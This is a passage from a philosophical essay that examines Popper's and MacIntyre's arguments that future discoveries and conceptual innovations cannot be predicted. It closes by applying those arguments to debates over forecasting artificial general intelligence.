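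Popper found this convincing, but *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an essay on the preface, points out that he accepted it was not a proof. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* goes further and calls the argument a fallacy. It argues that Popper defines future knowledge as knowledge that people do not have yet, so it is true by definition that nobody has it yet. The essay compares a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answer to a question whose answer they don't know. The reason is true, but it does not show that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, Popper's definition does not show how much of what people will know in 2100 is beyond anyone's reach today.

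The same essay mentions that some people in the early twentieth century foresaw television without knowing how to build a set. They anticipated the invention and roughly what it would do, but not how it would work. The short argument shows that nobody can know the whole content of a discovery before making it, but it doesn't settle how much people can know about a discovery without knowing its content.

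According to Baczyński (1999), in *Refutacja determinizmu naukowego w ujęciu Karla R. Poppera*, a Polish study of his work, Popper defined the growth of knowledge as people coming to accept theories that they now reject or have never heard of. The theories need not be new. Physicists, for example, had the theory of the Higgs boson and could describe its discovery in great detail for decades before they knew that the particle existed. Popper's remark about tomorrow is therefore not enough for theories that are already on paper, and he needed a different argument for them.

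### The self-prediction proof

Popper first published his argument in 1950 and developed it in chapter III of *The Open Universe*, which he wrote in the 1950s and published in 1982. He credited the technique to a personal communication in about 1950 from Alan Turing, the mathematician who had worked out the theory of computing machines.

Popper argued against what he called "scientific" determinism. Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, had imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could therefore calculate the whole future. Popper placed this intelligence inside the world and called it a predictor. It could be a scientist or a calculating machine, but it had to obey the laws of physics and needed time to work. According to Baczyński, scientific determinism in this form holds that a predictor inside any closed physical system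 can predict the system's state at any future moment, to any chosen precision, from theories and initial conditions. The predictor must also be able to calculate beforehand how precisely it has to measure those conditions.

The proof makes nearly every assumption in the determinist's favor: the laws are deterministic, the machine has an exact statement of them, and it never makes a mistake. At noon, someone asks the machine to predict its own complete state at one o'clock.

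The machine first needs a description of the present state of the system, including itself. But writing that description changes the machine's state. Popper compared this to someone drawing a plan of the room they are sitting in. The plan is in the room too, so it would have to show itself, including the line the person is drawing at that moment.

Next, the machine has to calculate, which takes time. Its state at one o'clock depends on everything it does after noon, so it has to predict the steps of its own calculation as well.

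Finally, the machine has to write down its prediction of its own state at one o'clock. Suppose it finishes at ten to one. The written answer is then part of the machine at one o'clock, so a complete answer would have to contain a full copy of itself as well as a description of the rest of the machine. This is impossible, because the answer would have to be longer than itself. If the machine is still writing at one o'clock, the answer comes too late to be a prediction.

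A determinist might fairly reply that the answer could use shorthand, since programmers can write programs that print their own complete text. Shorthand saves space, but it does not generally save time. A machine that can work out its next hour only by simulating itself step by step cannot finish before the hour is over.

Popper's proof rules out a predictor that can predict all of its own future results, but some machines can easily predict what they will do. For example, a machine that will sit idle until one o'clock can print "I shall be idle". Turing had proved something similar in 1936, when he showed that no program can tell correctly, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Programmers can still prove that many particular programs stop.

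The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books, thought it reasonable that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty. He had already rejected Laplace's idea because nothing smaller than the universe could hold the necessary information. He also endorsed Popper's separate argument that in some systems a tiny difference at the start leads to an enormous difference later. If an error doubles every day, it grows about a thousandfold in ten days and a billionfold in thirty, so nobody can measure the present precisely enough for a long forecast.

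A different paradox concerns a machine that receives a prediction of what it will do and then does the opposite. Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, replies that this shows only that nobody can make a prediction while also acting to disprove it. That seems right, but it does not affect the timing argument, because Popper's machine does not act to disprove any prediction.

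### Predicting other people's discoveries

Popper extended the proof from one predictor to any number of them. A group of predictors working together is itself a larger predictor, so it cannot predict all its own results either. He concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future states of knowledge.

The argument is weakest here. Anthony O'Hear, another philosopher whose criticism Baczyński reports, points out that the proof concerns knowledge about one's own knowledge. It shows that a predictor cannot include itself completely in its predictions, which implies little about knowledge of the rest of the world. W. B. Gallie objected that an event may be settled in advance even if nobody can calculate it in time. Popper accepted this and answered that he had only meant to refute determinism presented as supported by science. Baczyński finds Popper's definition too narrow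 and worries that Popper could answer any critic by saying he meant some other determinism.

For forecasting, O'Hear's objection matters more than Gallie's. A forecaster usually wants to predict the discoveries of other people, who are separate from the forecaster even though they all belong to one society. Popper thought that to do this reliably, the forecaster would have to be superhuman and know almost everything relevant that the other person knew. This may well be true, but it would make the task very hard rather than logically impossible.

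Another difficulty with predicting from outside is that the prediction can influence the outcome. Popper called this the Oedipus effect, after the mythical king whose fate came about partly because of a prophecy. Suppose an institute in 1960 had forecast how many geologists would accept continental drift by 1970. Publishing the forecast might have changed some geologists' minds. The institute could have kept the forecast secret, but then it would have needed to predict that it would keep it secret. That depends on what its own members would learn and decide, so the institute would again have been trying to predict its own behavior.

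Forecasters can sometimes allow for this difficulty. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecaster can account for a forecast's influence on its own outcome. Suppose that 30% of geologists would accept the theory if the institute published no forecast, and that each percentage point in a published forecast persuades another 0.5% of geologists. If the institute publishes 30%, then 45% accept the theory and the forecast is wrong. If it publishes 60%, then 30% + 30%, or 60%, accept the theory and the forecast is correct. The institute needs to know how geologists will react to its forecast, but it doesn't need to predict everything about its own future.

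Popper also considered whether someone could predict a new theory without understanding it, for instance by predicting the shapes of the letters that a physicist will write. He replied that anyone who could do this could write the letters down today, so the theory would already exist and could start to have consequences. This reply works for the same reason as the short argument and has the same limit, because it applies only if the forecaster predicts every letter.

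Philosophers still disagree about how much Popper's arguments prove. Peter Urbach's *Is Any of Popper's Arguments against Historicism Valid?* (1978) concludes that none is. Eerik Lagerspetz's *Predictability and the Growth of Knowledge* (2004) reconstructs the growth-of-knowledge argument and defends it against some of its critics. The proof does seem to rule out a complete science of the future that includes its own future results. But the second step, as Popper worded it, rules out every prediction of the growth of knowledge, and neither of his arguments supports a claim that broad.

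### Conditional predictions and prophecies

Popper made another argument against historicism in a 1948 lecture, which he reprinted in *Conjectures and Refutations*. It starts from the conditional predictions that scientists usually make, which have the form "if X happens, Y will follow". A physicist predicts that if someone heats a kettle enough, the water will boil. An economist predicts that if goods are short, the government controls prices and nobody punishes illegal traders, a black market will develop. A prophecy asserts that Y will happen, without the condition.

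Scientists can sometimes turn a conditional prediction into an unconditional one. A doctor knows that if a patient has scarlet fever, a certain rash will appear. After diagnosing scarlet fever, the doctor can predict the rash. That prediction is as reliable as the rule and the diagnosis. Someone who predicted the rash because of a dream might also be right, but would have no reason to be confident.

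Forecasting over a long period requires knowing that the conditions will continue to hold. Popper argues that long-term prophecies can follow from scientific predictions only in systems that are "well-isolated, stationary, and recurrent". The solar system is one such system. Empty space protects it from outside interference, and its motions repeat, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. The life cycles of plants and animals come fairly close, provided that biologists ignore slow evolutionary change. Modern society is neither isolated nor repetitive, and Popper includes new scientific discoveries among his examples of what keeps changing its conditions.

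Popper is surely right that eclipses are a poor model for revolutions, but his three requirements seem too strict. *Why longtermism isn't an idea* mentions a forecast that Uranus's moons Desdemona and Cressida will collide in about a million years. The collision will happen only once and will end the regular motion of both moons. Astronomers can still forecast it because the moons are well isolated and the law of gravity will continue to hold. Isolation and a good law seem to be enough, and recurrence mainly gives people more chances to check their forecasts. An unprecedented event can therefore be predictable, although society is not well isolated from new ideas.

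Popper thought the main task of social scientists was to trace the unintended results of deliberate actions. For example, someone who urgently wants to buy a house does not want prices to rise, but tends to raise them by entering the market. He thought social scientists could also state what governments cannot do, as physicists state that nobody can build a perfectly efficient machine. His example, which he considered promising but unsettled, was that a government cannot have full employment without inflation.

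Popper accepted that history sometimes repeats itself, and that someone who studies how new religions or tyrannies have arisen could foresee similar cases to a limited extent. Petrusek (1991), in *Ignoramus et ignorabmus*, a Czech essay for Popper's ninetieth birthday, sets a stricter limit, arguing that only the everyday, repetitive routine of social life is predictable. *Can we predict the future course of history?* allows for somewhat more, giving the example of Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of how societies change and tests them on historical data without prophesying what will happen next.

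The loss would still be serious for anyone who wants a science of long-run change. Rosenberg (1993), in *Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction*, holds that an addition to scientific knowledge should have to pass tests of predictive success. If that is right, unpredictable discoveries make long-run theories hard to test, as well as making their forecasts fail. When a prediction about the next century fails, the theory's defenders can blame an invention that nobody foresaw, so the failure is weak evidence against the theory. Tests over short periods avoid much of this problem, but a theory that passes them may still fail over a century.

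### Laws and trends

Popper thought historicists believed in long-range prophecy partly because they confused trends with laws. A law describes what happens whenever certain conditions hold, at any place or time, while a trend is a fact about a particular place and period, such as the growth of the world's population since 1900. A trend can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change, and nobody can tell from the trend alone that this will happen. For example, a child who is one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at age two will not keep growing a foot every year.

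Popper accepted that trends exist and are useful to observe, but he thought they need an explanation. Once people know which conditions produce a trend, they can make a conditional prediction that it will continue as long as those conditions last. For example, a doctor who understands how bones grow knows roughly when a child will stop growing. A forecaster who extends a trend without such knowledge is guessing that nothing important will change, though for a few years that is often a good guess.

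Farnam Street, a blog about decision-making, gives a "Law of Increasing Technological Complexity" as a modern candidate for a historicist law, and doubts that anyone could test it. The law's defenders could interpret almost any event as consistent with it. The trend may be real, but calling it a law implies that it must continue, which the evidence does not show.

In practice, many forecasts combine laws and trends. *Why longtermism isn't an idea* contrasts climate forecasts, which rest on physical laws, with forecasts of superintelligence, which in its view rest only on trends. It replies to the researcher Max Daniel, who had argued that the two differ in degree and not in kind. The physics of the greenhouse effect supports a strong conditional prediction that a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the Earth by an amount within a known range. But forecasting the actual temperature in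 2100 also requires estimating how much carbon dioxide people will emit, which depends on trends in population and energy use and on what engineers will invent. So at least for the climate, Daniel seems to be right that the difference is partly one of degree.

The growth of knowledge is a trend by Popper's definition. Scientists have made discoveries for centuries, but no law guarantees that they will continue, or that discoveries will keep changing history as much as they have. Popper's argument applies to the future only if both trends continue. Lagerspetz defends the argument but concludes that it rests on a weak form of historicism. This need not be a fatal problem, since it is reasonable to expect more discoveries. But if Popper may rely on a well-supported trend, he can hardly object when other forecasters do the same.

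### What, whether, when and how likely

Popper's argument is strongest against predictions of a discovery's content. Nobody in 1990 could have written out the human genome sequence without already knowing it. Yet the planners of the Human Genome Project correctly predicted that scientists would learn the sequence, and roughly when. The physicists who relied on the no-lose theorem could say that there was a discovery to make, but not which one it would be.

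Mathematics has even cleaner examples. Among numbers with a hundred digits, about one in 230 is prime. Someone who has a computer test a random stretch of a thousand such numbers should expect to find about four primes, and the chance of finding none is only about 1%. They can predict how much they will learn, and when, without knowing any of the primes in advance.

In all these cases, people knew how to find the answer, but Szilard had neither a method for finding his element nor a theory implying that it existed. Popper's argument would not have made it contradictory to predict in 1933 that someone would find it by 1940. But physics would have given a forecaster little reason for confidence, and he would have had to rely on weaker evidence, such as how often scientists had solved comparable problems. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre used the example of the wheel to raise a further question,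 whether people can even describe an invention that needs a wholly new idea.

Popper's proof also does not directly address probabilistic forecasts. His predictor had to derive a system's future state to any specified precision, whereas a forecaster who gives a discovery a 40% chance does not claim to have done this. The proof therefore does not rule out well-calibrated forecasts of discoveries, although it gives no reason to think that anyone can make them.

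Popper's short argument has a counterpart in probability theory. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that chemists will find a certain kind of material within ten years, and an important experiment is due next year. The forecaster will raise the figure to 70% if the experiment succeeds and lower it to 20% if it fails. To be consistent, the forecaster must give the experiment a 40% chance of success, because 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 20 = 40. Someone already sure the experiment would succeed should be at 70% today. People can therefore expect to change their minds without being able to say in which direction. This is perhaps the most useful form of his point that we cannot know today what we shall know only tomorrow.

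Unknown ideas also make probability estimates less reliable. A forecaster can list the known methods and estimate the chance that each will work. The forecaster must also allow for methods that nobody has thought of, and cannot estimate their chance of success by examining them. Past cases may suggest a figure, but it will depend heavily on which cases the forecaster chooses.

The same uncertainty is a reason to doubt confident predictions that a discovery will never come. Popper wrote that the origins of life and of consciousness were "at present, and perhaps for ever, beyond our scientific understanding". Maynard Smith objected in his review that Popper was too ready to treat problems as insoluble, and said he hoped to live to see the origin of life explained. It was still unexplained when Maynard Smith died in 2004, but that does not show that it will never be explained.

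## MacIntyre's argument that a new concept cannot be predicted

Under Popper's argument, someone can still predict that a discovery will come without claiming to know its content. In *After Virtue*, MacIntyre (1981) argued that nobody can predict even the arrival of some discoveries, because nobody can say what they are predicting. He took his main example from Popper, whose lectures he had attended as a student in London in the 1940s (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*).

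### Managers and their experts

*After Virtue* is mainly about why people cannot settle their moral disagreements. It has a chapter on prediction because MacIntyre wanted to know what entitles managers and officials to run other people's lives. He thought they justified their power and pay by claiming the expertise to predict what will happen if a government or company adopts one policy instead of another. That expertise would require a social science with laws that support strong predictions, and MacIntyre thought no such science existed. Blakely's *New Left Humanism, Analytic Philosophy, and Aristotle* traces his hostility to such claims to his time in the British New Left, a group of Marxists in the late 1950s. MacIntyre objected both to Stalin's party officials and to the West's faith in social engineering.

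MacIntyre took some of his evidence from the record of economists. He cited a study of forecasts for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The forecasts did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that inflation over the next six months would match the last six. He also wrote that no economist had predicted "stagflation", the combination of high inflation and a stagnant economy. That claim is too strong, because Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued in the late 1960s that inflation would stop holding down unemployment once people came to expect it.

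MacIntyre thought social scientists had made some discoveries. One of his examples is Oscar Newman's finding that crime in tall apartment buildings rises with height up to thirteen floors and then levels off. Another is James Davies's thesis that revolutions break out when conditions suddenly get worse after a period in which people's lives were improving and their hopes were rising. The historian Walter Laqueur offered Russia in 1917 and China in 1949 as counterexamples to Davies, yet social scientists kept the thesis. Nobody can say exactly when it fails, whereas a physicist can specify the temperatures and pressures at which the gas laws fail. MacIntyre thought generalizations like these were the best anyone could expect from social science, and that they should begin with "Characteristically and for the most part".

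Many managers would reply that they claim only modest competence. MacIntyre answered that modest competence could not justify the amount of power they hold. But somebody has to run a hospital, and a manager who guesses slightly better than other people may be a reasonable choice, even without scientific laws about how society works. MacIntyre's criticism works better against experts who claim to know how a policy will turn out decades later.

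### The wheel

MacIntyre identified four sources of unpredictability in human affairs. The first is radical conceptual innovation, which he explained with an imagined conversation in the Old Stone Age. One person predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first person struggles to describe a rim, a hub and spokes, and then realises that they have just invented the wheel by describing it, so nobody is going to invent it later.

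The argument has these steps:

1. To predict an invention, a person has to say what it is.
2. If the invention consists in a radically new concept, saying what it is requires forming that concept.
3. Forming the concept amounts to making the invention.
4. So anyone who predicts the invention has already made it.
5. So nobody can predict it as something still to come.

Unlike Popper's self-prediction proof, MacIntyre's argument does not depend on how long a calculation takes. A predictor with unlimited time and perfect data would face the same problem. MacIntyre applied the argument to quantum mechanics and special relativity and, outside science, to the first Greek tragedies and Martin Luther's doctrine that faith alone saves. He thought historians could still explain some innovations after they happened.

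The third step applies better to ideas than to machines. At the end of the Stone Age conversation nobody has a cart, so the first speaker could still sensibly predict that somebody will build a wheel that can carry a load within ten years. Once someone has stated Luther's doctrine, much less remains to be done. Scientific theories fall between the two, since physicists still have to find out whether a theory is true after someone has thought of it.

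### Flying machines

An obvious objection is that people imagined flight long before anybody flew. The Greeks told the story of Icarus, and Jules Verne wrote about flying machines in the nineteenth century. MacIntyre gave two replies.

His first was that "flying machine" is not a radically new concept. Anyone who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can put the two ideas together. MacIntyre called this an "additive construction" from concepts people already have, and his argument covers only concepts that nobody can build this way.

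He also replied that Verne predicted aeroplanes only in the same sense as Mother Shipton, a legendary English prophetess of the sixteenth century. MacIntyre was concerned with predictions that rest on good reasons, so a story or prophecy that happens to come true does not count.

The two replies set different requirements. A forecaster must be able to say what is coming and must also have grounds for expecting it. People could describe human flight thousands of years before they had good grounds for expecting it. By 1896, Otto Lilienthal had made many glides and Samuel Langley had flown an unpiloted, steam-powered model for about a kilometre, so an engineer could reasonably have predicted piloted, powered flight within a decade or two.

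### The gene, the transistor and quantum theory

MacIntyre's distinction is harder to apply to real discoveries, such as the gene, than to birds and machines. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that tiny particles carry traits from parents to offspring, which is an additive idea. Gregor Mendel had already gone further in a paper on crossing peas, published in 1866. He proposed that a plant has two units for each trait and passes on one of them at random, and that a unit can stay hidden for a generation without being diluted. In one experiment he counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, close to the three-to-one ratio this implies. Particles, pairs and chance were all familiar ideas, so the gene looks additive. Yet nobody had predicted it, and very few scientists noticed Mendel's paper when it came out. Familiar ideas can combine in an enormous number of ways, and the right combination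 may be very hard to find.

The transistor is even more plainly additive. Engineers in the 1920s amplified signals with vacuum tubes, which were hot and fragile, and wanted a solid device to do the same job. Julius Lilienfeld applied for a patent on one in 1925. Bell Laboratories produced the first working transistor in December 1947, after a deliberate search. But the physicists there relied on a quantum account of how electrons move through solids, which nobody had in 1925. An invention can therefore be easy to describe in advance and still depend on a radically new idea.

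Quantum theory is the best case for MacIntyre, though even here the new concept did not appear all at once. In 1900 Max Planck assumed that matter gives off and absorbs light energy only in packets of size

E = hf

where f is the frequency of the light and h is a constant. "A packet of energy" is arguably additive, and Ludwig Boltzmann had used such packets as a calculating device in 1877. By 1927 many physicists held that a particle has no definite position until someone measures it. Nobody could have reached that by adding old concepts together, because it changes what "position" means. But it is hard to pick a year in between when the theory became radically new.

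In April 1900 Lord Kelvin, the leading British physicist of the time, gave a lecture on two "clouds" over physics. One was the failure to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. The other was a problem with how energy divides among the motions of molecules. Relativity dealt with the first and quantum theory with the second. Kelvin did not foresee either theory, which is consistent with MacIntyre's claim that the content of a new concept cannot be predicted. But Kelvin had good reasons for saying that something needed fixing, and he knew which parts of physics had problems.

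All these judgments rely on hindsight. *What did Danto show?*, a paper on historical explanation, holds that people can describe an event well only once they have the right concepts, and mentions Darwin's visit to some glacial valleys. In 1831 Darwin spent hours examining the rocks in one of them, in Wales, without noticing the marks that glaciers had left, because he did not yet have the idea that glaciers had once covered the area. Similarly, a scientist facing an unsolved problem usually cannot tell whether the solution will be a new arrangement of old ideas or something radically new. So even if MacIntyre is right that nobody can predict radically new concepts, a forecaster often cannot tell whether a particular discovery will require one.

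The argument also risks becoming impossible to refute, because a defender can respond to any correct prediction of a discovery by saying that the concept must have been additive. The wheel itself may be additive. People can move a heavy stone on logs, and a wheel is roughly a slice of log that turns on a fixed rod. In MacIntyre's story, the speaker explains the wheel in words that both people already know, which suggests that their existing concepts were enough.

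### Theorems that nobody has proved yet

MacIntyre offered a second argument that does not depend on new concepts. He considered a computer program that is given information about the present state of mathematics and the talents of living mathematicians. The program must identify some statements that nobody has proved but that somebody will prove within ten years. MacIntyre said it would have to separate the provable statements from the unprovable ones. In 1936 the logician Alonzo Church showed that no mechanical procedure can do this for every statement in a system that includes ordinary arithmetic. MacIntyre concluded that it is "a truth of logic" that nobody can predict the future of mathematics.

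This does not follow. Church's theorem, like Turing's result about whether programs stop, leaves many particular cases easy to judge, and MacIntyre's program has to identify only some statements. A planned search for large primes would supply plenty of such statements. Neither Church's theorem nor Popper's proof prevents forecasts about harder problems from being right nine times out of ten.

MacIntyre's historical example has a similar weakness. He said that nobody could have rationally predicted Turing's proof, on which much of computer science depends. But in 1928 David Hilbert had challenged mathematicians to find a procedure that would decide whether any given statement follows logically from others. Church and Turing showed independently in 1936 that no such procedure exists. A mathematician in 1930 could not have written down either proof, and might well have guessed the answer wrong,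 as Hilbert did. It would still have been reasonable to expect someone to settle the question.

### Decisions, games and accidents

The second source of unpredictability is people's own decisions. Someone who has not yet chosen between two jobs cannot predict which one they will take. A friend might be able to, but the friend also has decisions still to make, and some of those may affect the choice. MacIntyre concluded that no observer can fully predict anyone. This argument is convincing when the observer is a friend or an employer, but it matters much less when the observer is a researcher abroad who writes down a forecast and tells nobody.

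MacIntyre considered a counterexample in which two identical twins who play chess always make the same move in the same endgame position. One of them is wondering whether to move a knight or a bishop when he hears that his brother faced this position yesterday. He can now predict that he will make the move his brother made, although he still doesn't know which piece he will move. MacIntyre therefore claimed only that people cannot predict their own undecided actions under the descriptions they are choosing between. They may be able to predict them under other descriptions.

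The third source is that social life resembles a game in which each player tries to predict the others while remaining unpredictable. Players also have reasons to mislead each other, and they often play several games at once. In MacIntyre's example, a union leader negotiating over wages is about to retire and may want a job from the employer, while a government representative at the same table is thinking of running for office.

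People in real conflicts also don't know in advance everything that will be involved. MacIntyre mentions a Battle of Gettysburg board game that a fairly good player can win on the Confederate side. The player is surely a worse general than Robert E. Lee, who lost, but knows from the start which units will fight and where the battlefield ends. In 1968 two researchers published a computer simulation of the Vietnam War, and the Tet offensive, a huge surprise attack that year, upset its predictions. They proposed adding the causes of the offensive to later versions, but MacIntyre thought this missed the point, because nobody has a complete list of the relevant factors beforehand.

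Some things in games can still be predicted, however. Nobody can be sure where a good penalty taker in football will aim next, but a statistician can estimate how many of a thousand kicks will go left, much as an insurer can estimate deaths.

The fourth source is pure accident. William III of England died after his horse stumbled on a molehill, and Napoleon had a cold at Waterloo, which MacIntyre says led him to hand over command to a marshal who made serious mistakes. *Social Emergence and Unpredictability* (Lohse, 2025) describes how an East German party spokesman improvised an answer at a press conference in November 1989, and the Berlin Wall opened that night. Some theorists take this as evidence that societies are chaotic in the mathematical sense, meaning that tiny differences grow until prediction becomes impossible. Lohse replies that no one has uncontroversially shown this for any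 society, because doing so would take suitable equations and far better data. He also mentions the objection that East Germany was already close to collapse by October, in which case the accident mostly affected the date.

### What MacIntyre thought people could predict

MacIntyre listed four things that let people make predictions. People keep to schedules, so a secretary who makes a phone call can expect another secretary to answer. They know statistical regularities, often without knowing the causes. (One of his examples, that suicides rise sharply around Christmas, is wrong. In the United States, December usually has one of the lowest rates of the year.) They know causal facts about nature, such as what malnutrition does. They also know causal facts about society, such as that class largely determined schooling in nineteenth-century Britain and Germany.

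One of the statistical regularities MacIntyre lists is that if more qualified scientists work on a well-defined problem, they will probably solve it sooner. He also accepted that researchers since Francis Galton, the Victorian statistician, had explained why some periods produce more discoveries than others. So he allowed forecasts about the pace of science, at least where scientists already know what problem they are trying to solve.

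MacIntyre did not claim to have proved that the rest will always be unpredictable. Someone might object that, by his own argument, he cannot rule out that a genius will invent a radically new theory next year that makes society predictable. MacIntyre answered that he had no proof against this but could "make nothing of the proposal". This answer is honest but weaker than his earlier statement that the idea of predicting a radically new concept is "conceptually incoherent".

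MacIntyre also had a practical reason for expecting society to remain unpredictable. Making it predictable would take an organisation that was itself predictable, but studies of companies by Tom Burns and G. M. Stalker suggested that organisations facing new problems work well only if they leave people free to use their own judgment. He also imagined machines that simulate a wide range of human behaviour, and held that they would be as unable as people to predict new concepts, even though an engineer could explain every movement they made.

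Before *After Virtue*, MacIntyre argued in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972) that attempts at scientific explanation in the social sciences are bound to fail because what they study is not predictable enough. Morrison (1972) rejected this in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, pointing out that it would make social science impossible. This objection applies less to *After Virtue*, which defends what social scientists find and attacks only the demand that they discover laws.

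Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of MacIntyre's paper but thought it did not need to appeal to unpredictability. In Taylor's view, many human events are unpredictable because people's understanding of what they are doing partly determines what the events are. For example, a crowd protesting about bread is no longer doing quite the same thing once it comes to see itself as making a revolution. A new concept can therefore change the behaviour that a social scientist was trying to predict.

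In *McIntyre on MacIntyre* (2010), Lee McIntyre, who is not related to Alasdair, is more hopeful about social science. Replying to a later paper, he argues that much of the messiness of social life comes from describing it badly. In one of his examples, shoppers could taste jam at a stall with either 24 kinds or six. About 3% of the tasters at the large stall later bought jam, against 30% at the small one. No shopper would have given "too many jams" as a reason, but that description identified a cause. However, when Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues pooled 50 experiments on the effect of having more choices in 2010, the average effect was close to zero and the results varied widely. The jam finding is therefore much like the generalisations MacIntyre said to expect, which hold in some places and have no clear limits.

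### Predicting a thing without saying what it is

Somebody in the Old Stone Age could have predicted that people would find an easier way to move loads than dragging them, without having the concept of a wheel. Like the people who foresaw television, a doctor in 1800 could have predicted a way to see inside a living body without cutting it open. MRI scanners now do this using the magnetism of atomic nuclei, which nobody in 1800 knew about.

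MacIntyre could reply that the doctor did not predict MRI, only that somebody would meet a certain need. But his own chess example allows this kind of prediction. The doctor is like the twin who knows that he will make his brother's move without knowing which piece he will move. For many purposes, it is enough to know that the need will be met. A hospital planner in 1800 would have found it very useful to know that such a device was coming, even without knowing how it would work.

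This way around the argument has limits. Describing what something does also requires concepts, which may not exist yet. Nobody in 1800 could have asked for a device to measure the spin of an electron. Being able to describe a goal is also no reason to think anyone will reach it. Inventors have known for centuries what a perpetual motion machine would do, but physics rules it out.

The wheel example also assumes that the forecaster belongs to the group that lacks the concept. Suppose a traveller from a people who already have wheels watches the two speakers' tribe moving stones on logs. The traveller could predict with good reason, and without telling them, that they will invent the wheel within a generation. Whether someone can predict an invention therefore depends on which concepts they already have, and when a discovery is new to everyone, nobody has the concept beforehand.

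But someone can predict that a new concept will come without already having that concept. "Within fifty years physicists will use a basic concept that nobody has today" is a clear statement, and the history of physics gives some reason to believe it. *Future of Science. How to Build and Assess Scenarios?* makes a related objection, that arguments against forecasting science assume the aim is to predict particular discoveries. Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, is closer to MacIntyre and expects much of what people will know in future to be inscrutable today. The two views are compatible, because the forecast about physics is plausible partly because it does not describe the new concept. To replace "fifty years" with a more exact date, a forecaster would have to count how often physicists have formed such concepts in the past, and MacIntyre's argument does not rule this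 out.

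## Whether these arguments apply to artificial general intelligence

Popper and MacIntyre were mostly writing about politics and social science, but several later critics have applied their arguments to forecasts of AGI. Erik Larson, who has worked on language software since 2000, uses MacIntyre's example of the wheel. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, and Vaden Masrani, a machine-learning researcher, both start from Popper. If these critics are right, people should not give dates for AGI, even with probabilities attached.

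### Larson's blueprint

Larson makes two easily confused arguments in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). One repeats the argument about the wheel. In a 2023 interview with Moritz, *The Myth of AI with Erik J Larson*, he said that knowing what an invention is means already having it. Nobody has the blueprint for AGI, he argued, so nobody can tell whether it is 30 years away, 300 years away or never coming. He was willing to extrapolate from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to a GPT-4.5, but not to a machine with general intelligence.

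The other argument is about how machines reason. Machine learning is a kind of induction, which means drawing a general rule from past examples, as when someone who has seen a thousand white swans concludes that all swans are white. Larson thinks general intelligence also needs abduction, which means guessing a plausible cause for a single surprising event, perhaps of a kind nobody has seen before. In the book's last chapter, *The End of Science?*, he holds that the two kinds of inference are provably distinct and that neither can be converted into the other. He concludes that deep learning, the method behind today's models, is "a dead end" and that AGI will need a fundamental discovery.

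The wheel example alone gives Larson's case little support, because "knowing what AGI is" can mean knowing what it would do or knowing how to build it. People knew what a flying machine would do long before anyone could build one. The argument about induction matters more, because it implies that AGI depends on an idea nobody has yet. It is also a claim about what machines can do, so evidence can count against it.

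### Deutsch on probabilities

In *Against Bayesianism*, Deutsch asks what a forecaster in 1900 could have predicted about the world's energy supply. He explains to Walker that scientists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know that they could get energy from it, so the forecaster would have left out nuclear power. Even if someone had told the forecaster that nuclear power was coming, the forecaster might have concluded that it would replace coal and oil and prevent global warming. That forecast would have missed the environmental movement's opposition to nuclear power.

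Most AGI forecasters would answer that they only give probabilities. Deutsch thinks this does not help, for roughly these reasons:

1. The outcome depends on ideas that nobody has had yet.
2. Nobody can say what those ideas will be or what they will lead to.
3. A probability is legitimate only if a good explanation supplies it.
4. No explanation available today covers ideas that do not exist yet.
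5. So nobody can know even the probability of the outcome.

Astronomers can calculate the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit Earth in the next thousand years, because they have a good theory of how such rocks move. They cannot do the same for objects from elsewhere in the galaxy. The philosopher Toby Ord has put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six. When Walker asked whether people should use such figures to set priorities, Deutsch said "absolutely not", apart from cases like the asteroids.

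Some of the predictions Deutsch himself praises don't meet the standard set by the third step. He admires Andrei Amalrik's *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* (1970) for explaining why the Soviet system could not last. The book made a dated forecast about a whole society, whose course new ideas could have changed in many ways, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. He also praises Jules Verne for reasoning that there must be land near the South Pole, since icebergs come from glaciers and glaciers form on land. If those predictions were legitimate because they rested on explanations, a dated forecast of AGI could be legitimate too, provided its author explained why existing methods will lead to AGI.

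A later essay on an online forum uses Deutsch's ideas against *AI 2027*, the scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote. Its premise is that people are "universal explainers", who create explanations that no data contained. Language models, on this view, only recombine their training data. The essay holds that AGI is possible but needs a breakthrough in philosophy. It concludes that nobody can forecast progress towards AGI, because predicting an explanation would mean already having it. It adds that forecasters who admit uncertainty only about the date still assume that AGI must come. That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats AGI as inevitable. But the essay also predicts that AI will automate narrow tasks and will not cause long-term unemployment. Those forecasts also depend on what people will discover, so Popper's argument counts against them just as much.

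### The climate comparison

In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion*, Masrani gives "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as an example of a completely nonsensical prediction. He thinks people who predict this are mistaking a trend for a law of inevitable technological progress, under which GPT-3 was one step closer to superintelligence than GPT-2.

Masrani was answering Max Daniel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who thought that AI and climate forecasts differ only in degree. Daniel argued that climate policy also relies on guesses about future inventions, yet nobody concludes that it is pointless. He added that AI forecasters can also make conditional predictions, such as that if Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) continues, a computer with the brain's processing power will cost a certain amount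 by a certain year. Masrani replied that such a prediction only extends a trend, while climate forecasts are based on physical laws.

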